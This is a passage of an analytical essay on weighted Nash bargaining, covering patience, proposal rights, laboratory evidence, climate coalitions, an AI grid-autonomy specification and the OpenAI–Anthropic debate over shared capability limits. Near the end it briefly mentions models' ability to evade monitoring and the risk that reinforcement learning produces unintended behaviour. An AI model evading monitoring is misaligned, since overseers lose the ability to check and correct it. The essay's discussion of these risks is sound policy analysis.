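Raise party 1's gains to the power 1/*ρ*₁ and party 2's to the power 1/*ρ*₂. The discount rates then cancel out, and

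*u*₁^(1/*ρ*₁) × *u*₂^(1/*ρ*₂) = *v*₁^(1/*ρ*₁) × *v*₂^(1/*ρ*₂).

The two possible agreements thus have the same weighted product. As the time between offers shrinks, they move towards each other along the frontier, and the point where they meet is the agreement with the largest weighted product. When we scale the exponents to sum to 1, party 1's weight is

*w*₁ = *ρ*₂/(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂).

If party 1 has a discount rate of 5 percent a year and party 2 has a rate of 10 percent, party 1's weight is two thirds. With one offer a year, party 1 would get 0.683 of the total if it made the first offer and 0.650 if party 2 did. With daily offers, it hardly matters who goes first. The parties in this model agree at once because they foresee what they would lose by refusing.

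A small population can have more weight than a large one if it is more patient. Yu and colleagues use discount rates of 3.6 percent for Japan and 14.4 percent for India. If the two countries divided a sum under this model, India would have a weight of 0.20, although it has roughly ten times as many people as Japan.

Parties may also settle because they fear that a refusal will end the talks. When both face the same risk of breakdown and neither minds waiting, the outcome approaches the symmetric Nash solution. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, combine this fear with impatience. If the talks break down at a rate of *λ* per year, the exponent on party *i*'s gain is 1/(*λ* + *ρ*ᵢ), where *ρ*ᵢ is the party's discount rate. If party 1's discount rate is 5 percent and party 2's is 10 percent, party 1's share of the total weight is 0.67 with no risk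 of breakdown, 0.57 when *λ* is 10 percent, and 0.51 when *λ* is 100 percent. Greater patience therefore gives a party little advantage when the talks are likely to break down soon.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), the parties themselves create the risk of breakdown, which rises with how tough each chooses to be. Identical parties get equal shares, however many there are, and a more risk-averse party gets less.

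These weights depend heavily on the details of the model. Suppose each party loses a fixed amount per round of delay instead of a percentage of its gain. If party 1 makes the first offer and loses 0.01 per round while party 2 loses 0.02, party 1 gets the entire sum, a division that no pair of positive weights produces. If the losses are swapped, party 1 gets only 0.01.

The model of alternating offers also gives no definite answer for three parties. In an example by Avner Shaked, three parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If each values a gain one round later at no less than half its present value, any division can be an equilibrium. Theorists can restore a single answer by requiring strategies that ignore past offers, but Binmore and colleagues, in their survey, find that assumption hard to justify even for two parties, because it means that nobody learns from an opponent's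 past behaviour. Anbarci and Sun point out that economists also cite patience as the source of unequal weights in models where everyone has the same discount rate and patience would therefore give equal weights.

### The right to propose and the need to ratify

Models with random proposers extend more easily to several parties. Suppose party *i* makes each proposal with probability *p*ᵢ, and the talks continue after a refusal with probability *δ*. Let *V*ᵢ be party *i*'s average share of a sum of 1. Nobody accepts less than *δ* times their average share, so a party that proposes offers the others exactly that and keeps 1 − *δ*(1 − *V*ᵢ). Party *i*'s average share is therefore

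*V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × [1 − *δ*(1 − *V*ᵢ)] + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *δV*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(1 − *δ*) + *δV*ᵢ,

which gives *V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. A party that makes half of the proposals gets half of the sum on average. If *δ* is 0.95, for example, it gets 0.525 when it proposes and 0.475 when someone else does. A delegation might make more proposals because it holds the chair or has more staff to draft texts.

Whoever sets the rules of a bargaining procedure can produce any weight. Anbarci and Sun describe a two-party procedure in which party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 replies with a counteroffer and a probability *p* that the talks continue. If they do, party 1 chooses between the counteroffer and its own proposal multiplied by *p*^*β*, where *β* is a number set by the rules. With *β* at 0.25, party 1 has a weight of 0.8 and can safely ask for 0.8 of a sum of 1. If it asks for 0.9, party 2 sets the probability that the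 talks continue at 62 percent, and party 1's expected share falls to 0.5. With *β* at 1, the parties have equal weights. The procedure shows that strategic bargaining can lead to a weighted solution, but it gives no independent reason to choose one value of *β* over another.

A group's internal rules can also affect its share. In Yoo and Sethi's model of treaty ratification, a stricter ratification rule raises a group's total share. A larger membership does not, although it does in Vidal-Puga's procedure. The University of Utah explains the effect of the stricter rule with the example of a treaty between Canada and the United States. If a simple majority of senators could ratify it, Canada could offer terms that benefited only 26 of the 50 states. With a two-thirds rule, the terms have to attract the senators of 34 states, so Canada has to offer more in total.

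Appointing a committee to negotiate has the opposite effect in this model. Members outside the committee know they cannot shape a later proposal, so they accept less, and the group's total share falls. In the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico, the United States got more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use. In return, it gave Mexico more water from the Colorado, which mostly supplied farmers in California. A senator from Texas chaired the committee that handled important parts of the negotiations. This division among the states fits the model, though a single treaty cannot confirm it.

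In an earlier version of the paper, Sethi and Yoo (2020) found that a smaller group gets more in total, which would give dictatorships an advantage over democracies. The effect of size therefore depends on the details of the model, but neither version gives a larger population a larger share. Macartan Humphreys found that ratification requirements consistently help negotiators when the people who ratify act strategically, so a country can increase its power by making its ratification rules stricter, even if it represents no more people than before.

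### How people bargain in the laboratory

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested several bargaining solutions with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could exchange offers and messages freely. Participants earned money from their hens' eggs. The experiment had twelve situations, which differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person would have without an agreement, and whether high earnings were taxed.

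In the first situation, both participants had hens that laid one egg each, and each would have had 30 hens without an agreement. Nearly all pairs took 75 hens each. In the second, one participant's hens laid two eggs each. Scale invariance would still require an equal division of the hens, but most pairs gave this participant only 50, so that both earned the same amount of money. Stake weights would have given them 90 hens, because they had twice as much money at stake. The bargainers compared their gains, but they used the comparison to help the person who earned less from each hen.

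The most successful solutions reflected this concern for equal earnings. One of them, "deal-me-out", gives both parties the same payoff unless that would leave one with less than its disagreement payoff. In that case, this party gets exactly its disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest.

| Solution | Share of agreements that match it | Average distance from the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 45.5% | 20.6 |
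| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the solutions often coincide. Equal payoffs were the most common outcome, but deal-me-out came closest on average because it also accounts for very unequal fallbacks.

Participants made little use of a strong fallback. Under the symmetric Nash solution, each additional hen in a participant's fallback should add half a hen to their share. The actual effect was about a tenth of a hen, and about three tenths in the most unequal situations. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, describe such restraint as a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. About 15 percent of the agreements in Paris and Tokyo gave one person less than their fallback, which no weighted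 Nash solution allows. But generosity had limits, since no pair chose equal payoffs in the situation where this would have left one of them 62 percent below their fallback.

Navarro and Veszteg also looked for differences in personal bargaining power by estimating how many more hens each participant obtained than the situation could explain. The most common difference was zero, and advantages of more than 10 hens were extremely rare. They concluded that the data do not support the extensive use of asymmetric solutions in this kind of bargaining. This is good evidence against weights that represent personal skill, but weaker evidence about weights that represent patience or the right to propose, because the experiment gave neither participant an advantage in these respects.

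The students in the Paris and Tokyo experiments also bargained individually for their own money and could see what the other person would earn. Delegates may find it harder to justify to their constituents a deal worth less than their fallback, and in Anesi and Buisseret's model, members of a group favour tougher offers than they would make alone. Delegates might therefore behave more like the parties in Nash's theory than the students did, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

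### Counting the same power twice

An analyst who adds power weights to the Nash solution may count an advantage that is already in the disagreement point. In the earlier example with a sum of 1 and a disagreement point of (0.4, 0), party 1 gets 0.70 under equal weights. An analyst who sees this division might conclude that party 1 has a bargaining power of 0.7 and use that number as its weight, without changing the disagreement point. Party 1 then gets

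0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82.

The fallback has now raised party 1's share twice, first from 0.50 to 0.70 and then from 0.70 to 0.82.

Patience can cause the same mistake in a way that is harder to see. Suppose party 1 has a discount rate of 5 percent and values a share *x* received after *t* years at *x* × *e*^(−0.05*t*). Squaring this expression gives *x*² × *e*^(−0.10*t*), which ranks all shares and dates in the same order. Party 1 now appears to have party 2's discount rate of 10 percent, and the exponent on *x* represents its greater patience. The symmetric solution maximizes *x*²(1 − *x*), so party 1 gets two thirds, as it should. If the analyst also gives party 1 a weight of two thirds for being patient, it gets four fifths.

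The correct disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. In the model that combines impatience with a risk of breakdown, suppose both parties have a discount rate of 5 percent a year and party 1 would receive 0.4 if the talks broke down. The survey by Binmore and colleagues shows that the relevant disagreement utility is 0.4 × *λ*/(*λ* + 0.05), where *λ* is the annual rate of breakdown. This is less than 0.4 because party 1 may have to wait for the breakdown. If *λ* is 10 percent, the disagreement utility is 0.27 and party 1 gets 0.63. Party 1 gets close to 0.70 only if the risk of breakdown matters much more than delay, and it gets 0.50 if there is no risk of breakdown.

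Inferring power from outcomes is also unreliable because a player can do well without influencing the outcome. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, describe a cake that goes entirely to player 1 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a division and keeps everything. Player 1 gets 90 percent of the cake on average but has no influence, because the outcome would be the same whatever player 1 wanted. They therefore measure power by how much the outcome would change if a player's preferences changed, which gives player 1 a power of zero.

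They also describe an alliance of a hawkish, a dovish and a moderate country that agrees on a moderate policy. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. An analyst who fits weights to this one agreement cannot tell which happened, and the weights may not predict the next agreement.

### Climate agreements under different weights

Yu and colleagues show how much the choice of power weights can matter. In their model, each of the twelve regions first decides whether to sign a climate agreement. The signatories then choose the emissions cuts that maximize their total payoff over a hundred years and use payments to divide the gains according to the weighted Nash solution. The disagreement point is what each region would get if nobody cooperated. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

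Yu and colleagues compared equal weights with weights proportional to each of five quantities: a region's discount factor, the emissions it cuts, the cost of those cuts, the inverse of its benefits from lower emissions, and its GDP. For each set of weights, the table shows the stable coalition with the highest global payoff. The last column gives the share of the gain from full cooperation among all twelve regions that this coalition achieves.

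| Basis of the weights | Best stable coalition | Share of the possible global gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | China, India, Brazil | 9% |
| Discount factor | Russia, China, Brazil | 8% |
| Emissions cuts | China, rest of the world | 8% |
| Cost of the cuts | China, rest of the world | 8% |
| Low climate damages | China, Brazil | 2% |
| GDP | United States, high-income Asia, China, Brazil | 23% |

"Rest of the world" is one of the twelve regions and covers the countries that do not belong to any other.

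GDP weights work best because they bring in the United States, which receives a weight of 0.67 in its coalition. China's weight there is only 0.16, compared with a third in the coalition with India and Brazil, but the agreement is more ambitious, so China's payoff is 430 billion dollars instead of 297 billion. The United States would do better if it stayed out and China, India and Brazil formed a coalition, with a payoff of 4,358 billion dollars instead of 4,127 billion.

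Some of the weights are questionable measures of power. The weights for patience are proportional to yearly discount factors, which are close to 1 for every region. Between the United States and China, they would be 51 and 49 percent. The alternating-offers model, in which a party's weight depends on the ratio of the discount rates, would give about 68 and 32 percent. The study may therefore understate the effect of patience.

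Weighting by cost compensates a region twice for the same effort. The payments first bring each signatory's payoff, net of all its costs, up to what it would get without cooperation, and then the remaining gain is shared out. A region with expensive cuts is therefore reimbursed and also receives a larger share of the gain.

Vulnerability to climate damages raises a region's weight if weights reflect stake, but lowers it if they reflect power. Yu and colleagues give a vulnerable region less weight because it is more eager for an agreement. In the coalition of China and Brazil, China's weight is therefore 0.43 and Brazil's is 0.57. An arbitrator who treated avoided damages as a stake would swap the two weights.

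### Whether agreements need power weights

A stable agreement may not have to reflect the power of its members, even though GDP weights succeeded. Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, also found that conventional ways of sharing the gains, including the Nash solution, failed in a numerical exercise on climate cooperation. But both Colmer and Yu and colleagues examined an alternative that does not use power weights. It first guarantees each member what that member could get by leaving while the others continue to cooperate, and then divides whatever remains.

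With this guarantee, the model of Yu and colleagues has more than 190 stable coalitions, some with six members. The best consists of Europe, China, India and the rest of the world, and achieves 36 percent of the possible gain, compared with 23 percent for the best coalition under GDP weights. Because every member already gets at least as much as it would by leaving, an arbitrator could divide the remainder by GDP or by population without changing which coalitions are stable.

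The guarantee matters because a region that leaves can still benefit from other regions' emissions cuts. Russia would get 836.6 billion dollars if nobody cooperated. It would get 884.8 billion if China and Brazil cooperated without it, and 884.9 billion if it joined them under equal weights. The Nash formula counts the whole increase over the no-cooperation figure as Russia's gain, although Russia would get almost all of it without joining.

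When every party can veto an agreement, none can leave and still enjoy its benefits. If one leaves, they all end up at the disagreement point, and bargaining with any positive weights makes each party at least as well off as that. In the climate model's two-region coalitions, for example, neither member ever wants to leave, whatever the weights. So an agreement that needs everyone's consent does not need power weights to keep its members from leaving. A powerful party might still refuse to sign if it expects to get more by bargaining on its own.

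On the normative reading of the Nash solution, power weights face a stronger objection because they reward parties for being powerful, including for the harm they can do. Suppose two parties divide a sum of 1, and party 1 can credibly threaten to make party 2 lose 0.4 if the talks fail, while losing 0.1 itself. The disagreement point becomes (−0.1, −0.4), and party 1 gets 0.65 instead of 0.50. This may be an accurate prediction, but an arbitrator who gave party 1 a weight of 0.65 because it could make this threat would reward it even if it never did. Binmore and colleagues warn in their survey that models of negotiation are only peripherally relevant to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the role of economic power may be controversial, but reply that some regions with a high GDP, such as China and India, have a fairly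 low income per person.

An arbitrator who needs a powerful party's consent can account for its power in the disagreement point instead of the weights. Suppose bargaining over a sum of 1 would waste a tenth of it and give party 1 two thirds of the rest, so the parties could expect 0.6 and 0.3. The arbitrator can treat these amounts as the disagreement point and divide the remaining 0.1 in proportion to population. If party 2 represents 80 percent of the people, the parties get 0.62 and 0.38. Party 1 accepts because it gets slightly more than it would by bargaining, but its power has still determined how nine tenths of the sum are divided. If both parties had agreed in advance to be bound by the arbitrator's decision, party 1 could not go back to bargaining, and the arbitrator could divide the whole sum by population, with 0.2 for party 1 and 0.8 for party 2.

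## Unequal parties bargaining over an AI specification

Parties who use the same AI system must share one set of rules, so a weight can only move those rules towards what one party wants, as it moved the neighbours' temperature.

Suppose two regions share an electricity grid and want an AI system to help run it. In their specification, they must agree on which states the system has to avoid (such as a blackout), how high a probability of those states they will tolerate, and how to score the system's remaining options. The score might reward low costs or quick repairs. Even a forbidden state needs a tolerated probability, because nobody can prove that storms will never cause a blackout.

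David Dalrymple, who directed the Safeguarded AI programme before Ammann, described how people and AI systems would check such a specification. AI systems would help experts build the world model, and teams of people would audit it. Another AI system would search for the proof, and a separate program would check it. The proof would cover every starting condition that the model treats as plausible, whereas ordinary tests cover a finite number of situations. This matters in bargaining because a cap is worth little to a cautious party that cannot check whether the system keeps to it.

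### ARIA's call for bargaining solutions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, pays for the programme. In October 2024, when Ammann was already helping to run the programme, ARIA invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how groups of stakeholders could agree on specifications. It offered £3.4 million to two to six teams, for up to 18 months.

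One open problem in the call was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and tolerance of risk are irreconcilable. Another was to find out what risks a society accepts. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation often express this as a curve showing the maximum acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. ARIA wanted to adapt such curves to AI.

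Ammann's programme funded six teams, the most the call allowed. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads the project closest to bargaining theory, which uses social choice to aggregate safety preferences. Social choice, the theory of collective decisions, usually starts from votes or rankings and needs no disagreement point. It therefore suits groups that have to reach a decision, while bargaining theory is better for parties who can leave without an agreement. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation about specifications. The other four projects cover law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and verifying safety without exposing private data.

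Late in 2025, Ammann's programme dropped its plan to build specialised AI systems that would use its tools and decided to expand the tools instead. In May 2026 it published a new thesis focused on this toolkit and on cybersecurity, and it is now spending 22 million pounds on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove software and hardware secure. It has left existing contracts for work on the tools unchanged. Bargaining is less urgent in cybersecurity, because hardly any legitimate party wants a program that intruders can take over. Conflicts over specifications are sharper where a system's benefits and risks fall on different people.

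### A permitted level of autonomy

The two regions face such a conflict if they must decide how much the grid system may do without a human operator's approval. Let *t* be the share of decisions the system may make alone, from 0 to 1. Region 1 is short of operators, so its gain equals *t*. Region 2 has plenty of operators and mainly wants the system's advice, which it gets at any value of *t*, but it fears blackouts.

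Suppose blackouts happen when two unapproved decisions combine badly, so the risk grows with the square of *t*. In the world model, the yearly probability of a blackout is 1 percent times *t*². Region 2's gain is 1 − *t*², so at full autonomy the risk cancels out the value of the advice. If the regions don't agree, they do without the system and neither gains anything.

With a weight of *w* for region 1 and 1 − *w* for region 2, the weighted Nash solution maximizes

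*w* log *t* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *t*²).

At the maximum, a small increase in *t* adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

*w*/*t* = 2(1 − *w*)*t*/(1 − *t*²).

Multiplying out gives *w*(1 − *t*²) = 2(1 − *w*)*t*², and therefore

*t* = √(*w*/(2 − *w*)).

| Populations of regions 1 and 2 | Region 1's weight | Autonomy *t* | Tolerated yearly probability of a blackout | Gains of regions 1 and 2 |
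|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11% | 0.33 and 0.89 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33% | 0.58 and 0.67 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.67% | 0.82 and 0.33 |

The middle row also gives the result for regions of any size if the arbitrator weights them equally. If the weights are proportional to the square root of population and one region has four times as many people as the other, *t* is 0.45 or 0.71, depending on which region is larger.

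With a weight of 0.2, region 1 gains more than the 0.2 it would get on a straight frontier, because the first steps towards autonomy reduce region 2's gain only slightly. At *t* = 0.33, region 2 has lost only 0.11 of its best possible gain. But people in region 2 face six times as much risk in the last row as in the first, with the same grid and the same fears, because of how many people live in each region. Whether that is fair depends on the arguments for and against population weights for common rules.

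We can also use the formula in reverse to find the weight that a given level of autonomy *t* implies for region 1, which is 2*t*²/(1 + *t*²). Half autonomy gives region 1 a weight of only 0.4. This is a useful check on claims that the midpoint treats both sides equally, though negotiators who make those claims may reasonably dispute the utilities used in the calculation.

ARIA's call suggested merging the parties' specifications into a function that scores each trajectory, meaning each possible course of events. The weighted Nash solution is not in general an average of such scores, because it multiplies the parties' expected gains. Once the regions know the solution, however, they can construct a score that leads a system to it. They add up their gains, after multiplying each region's gain by its weight divided by what it gains at the solution. If region 1 has a weight of 0.8, the multipliers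 are 0.8/0.816 = 0.98 and 0.2/0.333 = 0.60, and the combined score is

0.98*t* + 0.60(1 − *t*²),

which is largest at *t* = 0.82, as it should be. On a straight frontier many agreements would tie, so the score would need an additional rule to choose among them. The regions would also have to recalculate the multipliers whenever the available options or their fallbacks changed.

### When the regions have different fallbacks

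Suppose region 1 could buy a simpler system for its own part of the grid, which would give it 0.4 without an agreement. The condition for the maximum becomes

*w*(1 − *t*²) = 2(1 − *w*)*t*(*t* − 0.4).

If region 2 has the fallback instead, the fraction under the square root in the earlier formula is multiplied by 1 − *d*₂, where *d*₂ is region 2's disagreement utility. The same formula applies if region 2's old control system is failing and having no agreement would lower its utility by 0.5.

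| Disagreement point | *t* with *w* = 0.2 | *t* with *w* = 0.5 | *t* with *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A region with a fifth of the population and its own simpler system to fall back on gets almost as much autonomy as it would with equal weights and no fallback. If region 1 has four times region 2's population, it can get full autonomy when region 2 is desperate enough to accept the risk rather than keep its old system.

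The weights sometimes make no difference. Suppose region 1 may run the system for the whole grid as it likes if the talks fail. It would choose full autonomy, so the disagreement point is (1, 0). No agreement can be better for region 1, so full autonomy stands even if region 2 has 99 percent of the population. The same happens if a regulator imposes *t* = 0.3 whenever the regions fail to agree. The disagreement point is then (0.3, 0.91), and any change that helps one region hurts the other. When the parties disagree about a single number, whoever sets the default therefore determines the result, unless the parties can also bargain over something else or compensate each other.

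### Hard constraints and trade-offs

A region can ask that its demand be written into the specification as a hard constraint, which every acceptable policy must satisfy. Suppose region 2 demands a blackout risk of no more than 0.09 percent a year, which limits *t* to 0.3. If both regions accept this constraint, the result is *t* = 0.3 whenever region 1's weight is above about 0.17. Without the constraint, a weight of 0.99 would give *t* = 0.99.

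Both regions can already refuse an agreement, but a hard constraint also gives region 2 a veto over the terms. Region 1 can impose a constraint too. If region 1 requires *t* to be at least 0.6 and region 2 requires it to be at most 0.3, no policy satisfies the specification, and the verifier can only report that none exists. If each region's demands instead enter the weighted product through its gains, the formula finds a compromise, though perhaps not one that a small region would consider safe.

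Hard constraints suit outcomes that nobody wants, because ruling them out takes nothing away from either side. Protection for a small constituency should also be a constraint, not a better disagreement point. Suppose the arbitrator wants to guarantee region 2 a gain of at least 0.6. A constraint would limit *t* to 0.63. With equal weights, *t* would stay at 0.58 because region 2 already gains 0.67, so the constraint matters only if region 1 has more weight. Setting region 2's disagreement utility at 0.6 instead would lower *t* to 0.37 even with equal weights, because it treats the guarantee as a fallback that region 2 doesn't have and gives region 2 a share of everything above the guaranteed level.

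A hard constraint can hurt the party that demands it. Suppose the regions must cap both small and large accidents. Region 1 wants both caps to be lax, and region 2 wants both to be strict. Region 1 cares mostly about small accidents, which account for 0.8 of its possible gain, while large ones account for 0.2. For region 2, these shares are reversed. If a cap is set somewhere between lax and strict, each region gets a proportionate part of its possible gain from that cap.

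If the regions bargain over the two caps together, they choose a lax cap on small accidents and a strict one on large accidents, and each gains 0.8. This is the solution for every weight of region 1 between 0.2 and 0.8, so the regions can disagree about population weights within that range and still agree on the caps. Now suppose region 2 makes a strict cap on small accidents a hard constraint. Region 1 can then gain only from a laxer cap on large accidents. With equal weights, it gets five eighths of what it wants there, so region 1 gains 0.125 and region 2 gains 0.5. Region 2 gains less than before because the strict cap on small accidents matters little to it, and it has given up much of what it wanted on large accidents, which it cares about most.

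### What a proof can certify

A verifier may be able to prove that the system keeps the yearly probability of a blackout in the world model below 0.67 percent if the regions agree on *t* = 0.82, or below 0.11 percent if they agree on *t* = 0.33. Both proofs could be sound, but neither would be a reason to prefer a weight of 0.8 to one of 0.2.

A proof can also cover the bargaining calculation. Anyone can check that *t* = 0.82 maximizes the product of *t*^0.8 and (1 − *t*²)^0.2, which guards against an arbitrator who announces one set of weights and applies another. But the calculation takes the weights, the disagreement point and the regions' gains as given. No such proof can establish that the weights are fair, that region 2 would really get nothing without an agreement, or that region 2's representative included the interests of a minority in the region.

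The proof also depends on the world model, and the regions may have opposing interests in what that model contains. Suppose blackouts are really three times as likely as the model predicts. With equal weights, the regions would choose *t* = 0.58, believing that region 2 gained 0.67, but the extra risk would cancel out region 2's entire gain. If they knew the true risk, region 2's gain would be 1 − 3*t*² and they would choose *t* = 0.33. They would make the same choice under the original model if region 1 had a weight of 0.2. So if region 2 can't get more weight, it may be able to get the same result by persuading the modellers to be more pessimistic. Human audits of the world model are therefore part of the bargaining as well as the engineering, and each side has a reason to want its own experts among the auditors.

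### Systems that compute agreements

Some researchers have begun to automate the search for an agreement. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, criticizes how designers usually set fairness parameters on their own. It proposes a "Fairness Debt Contract" with three negotiable terms: how much disparity a system may show, how heavily to count harm, and how much accuracy to give up. In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, the paper compares four ways of negotiating the contract, including a hybrid that uses medians to narrow the options and then applies Nash bargaining.

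The hybrid reached an agreement in every round and produced a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. A unanimity rule never produced an agreement. The difference in totals is weak evidence against the Nash solution, which does not aim to maximize the total. But the failure of unanimity is a reason for concern about any method that relies on everyone's consent, at least with 20 parties.

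The paper's abstract mentions no weights for population size. If the median counts each stakeholder once, a delegate for ten million people influences it as much as a delegate for ten thousand. Counting people instead would help large groups too much. With four times as many people in region 1 as in region 2, the median person wants full autonomy. If the median stage then removed all options far from *t* = 1, region 2 would lose nearly everything before Nash bargaining began.

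In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained a diffusion model to propose Nash agreements without a full description of the feasible set. The model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps. It uses facts about each negotiator, such as their disagreement point and priorities, to produce a utility for each. During the last steps, a penalty steers the result away from outcomes below anyone's disagreement point and towards a larger Nash product.

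None of the model's proposals left a party below its disagreement point. On artificial problems with known solutions, the proposals reached 99.45 percent of the best possible Nash efficiency. On two collections of human negotiations, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, they reached 88.67 and 54.24 percent. These scores were 20 to 60 percentage points higher than those of models that imitate such data, partly because human negotiators often settle for agreements that waste possible gains.

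An efficiency of 54 percent is too low to distinguish between different bargaining weights. In the grid example, every *t* between 0.22 and 0.87 gives a Nash product of at least 54 percent of the maximum, and this range includes the solutions for all weights from 0.2 to 0.8. At 99.45 percent the range would shrink to between about 0.54 and 0.61, narrow enough to tell equal weights from 4-to-1 weights. Singh and colleagues aim for the symmetric solution. Their "priority weights" describe what each negotiator wants and are not exponents on anyone's gain, so the model does not weight parties by size. It could presumably learn to approximate a weighted product, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

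*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that AI negotiators need constraints that apply while they generate an agreement, because training alone is unreliable. It cites evidence that training an agent to maximize its own reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides in Deal or No Deal, but also a study in which a better sequence of training tasks restored most of it. This evidence supports caution about training more than abandoning it. Constraints can also cause a problem when the constituencies are unequal, because one that forces equal treatment of the two negotiators would rule out weighting them by population.

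Machine-learning researchers often make similar choices without calling them bargaining. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats groups in the data as parties and shows that each method of balancing a model's errors between groups implies a particular bargaining solution. Maximizing results for the worst-off group gives no weight to the group's size, just as adding copies of a party under a common rule does not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution. Minimizing the average error over everyone weights each group by its size.

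*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) accounts for population most directly. Developers often train language models on human evaluators' choices between pairs of answers. The paper shows how to infer from these choices what share of evaluators could hold each set of preferences, and how to train a model to reflect those shares. The method satisfies two standard axioms and two new ones, including one that requires proportionality. An adjustable setting balances proportionality against choosing the answer that would beat every other in a majority vote.

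Proportional alignment in this sense differs from a weighted Nash solution. Suppose 80 percent of people want full autonomy for the grid system and 20 percent want none. A strictly proportional policy would choose *t* = 1 with probability 0.8 and *t* = 0 with probability 0.2, for expected gains of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted Nash solution gives 0.82 and 0.33. Both groups do better because they value a moderate level of autonomy more than a gamble between extremes. Proportional answers make more sense for a chatbot that can respond differently on different occasions than for a grid that needs one rule. They also reflect the population of evaluators, who may not resemble the people the system affects.

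### OpenAI and Anthropic on capability limits

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits for their models. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit works like a forbidden state that is lifted when a condition is met, except that it binds developers instead of a single system.

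Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that perplexity per token is not comparable between the two companies. Tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text, and Anthropic's models use more of them per word. Suppose two models predict whole words equally well, with a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for.

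Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems through rewards.

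*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the scores behind this objection. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models with almost the same loss, scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also warned that developers could worsen their loss figures without weakening their models, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks of unintended behaviour. The reply recommends also tracking finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

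Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because its models would reach a limit on unadjusted loss per token sooner. But the comparisons are between OpenAI's models, so they don't depend on how Anthropic divides words into tokens. If the comparisons are right, a developer that relies mostly on reinforcement learning would give up less under a limit on loss than one that relies on pretraining. The choice of measure can favour one party as much as a weight can, and the companies have begun to bargain over the measure before anyone has proposed weights.

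The parties here are companies, and it is unclear whom they represent. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes the company's mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If two companies both represented everyone, and combined people's gains in the same way, they would rank every limit identically, so they would have nothing to bargain over and their weights would not matter. Disagreement between them must come from different beliefs about the risks, or from interests that humanity does not share, such as those of their shareholders.

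In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pressed the second possibility after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial interest is a good reason not to give a company the weight of everyone its models affect, though it does not make a proposed limit wrong. In an earlier statement, *governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI accepted that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

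Giving the public a representative may matter more than the exact weight that representative has. Suppose two companies choose between a lax limit, which gives each of them a gain of 0.5, and a strict one, which gives each 0.4. The public gains 0.1 from the lax limit and 0.8 from the strict one. If only the companies bargain, with equal weights, they choose the lax limit, because the product of their gains is 0.25 under the lax limit and 0.16 under the strict one. If the public also has a representative, and the companies split the remaining weight equally, the strict limit wins once the public's weight exceeds about 0.1. Weighting by population would give the public nearly all the weight, far more than this example requires.

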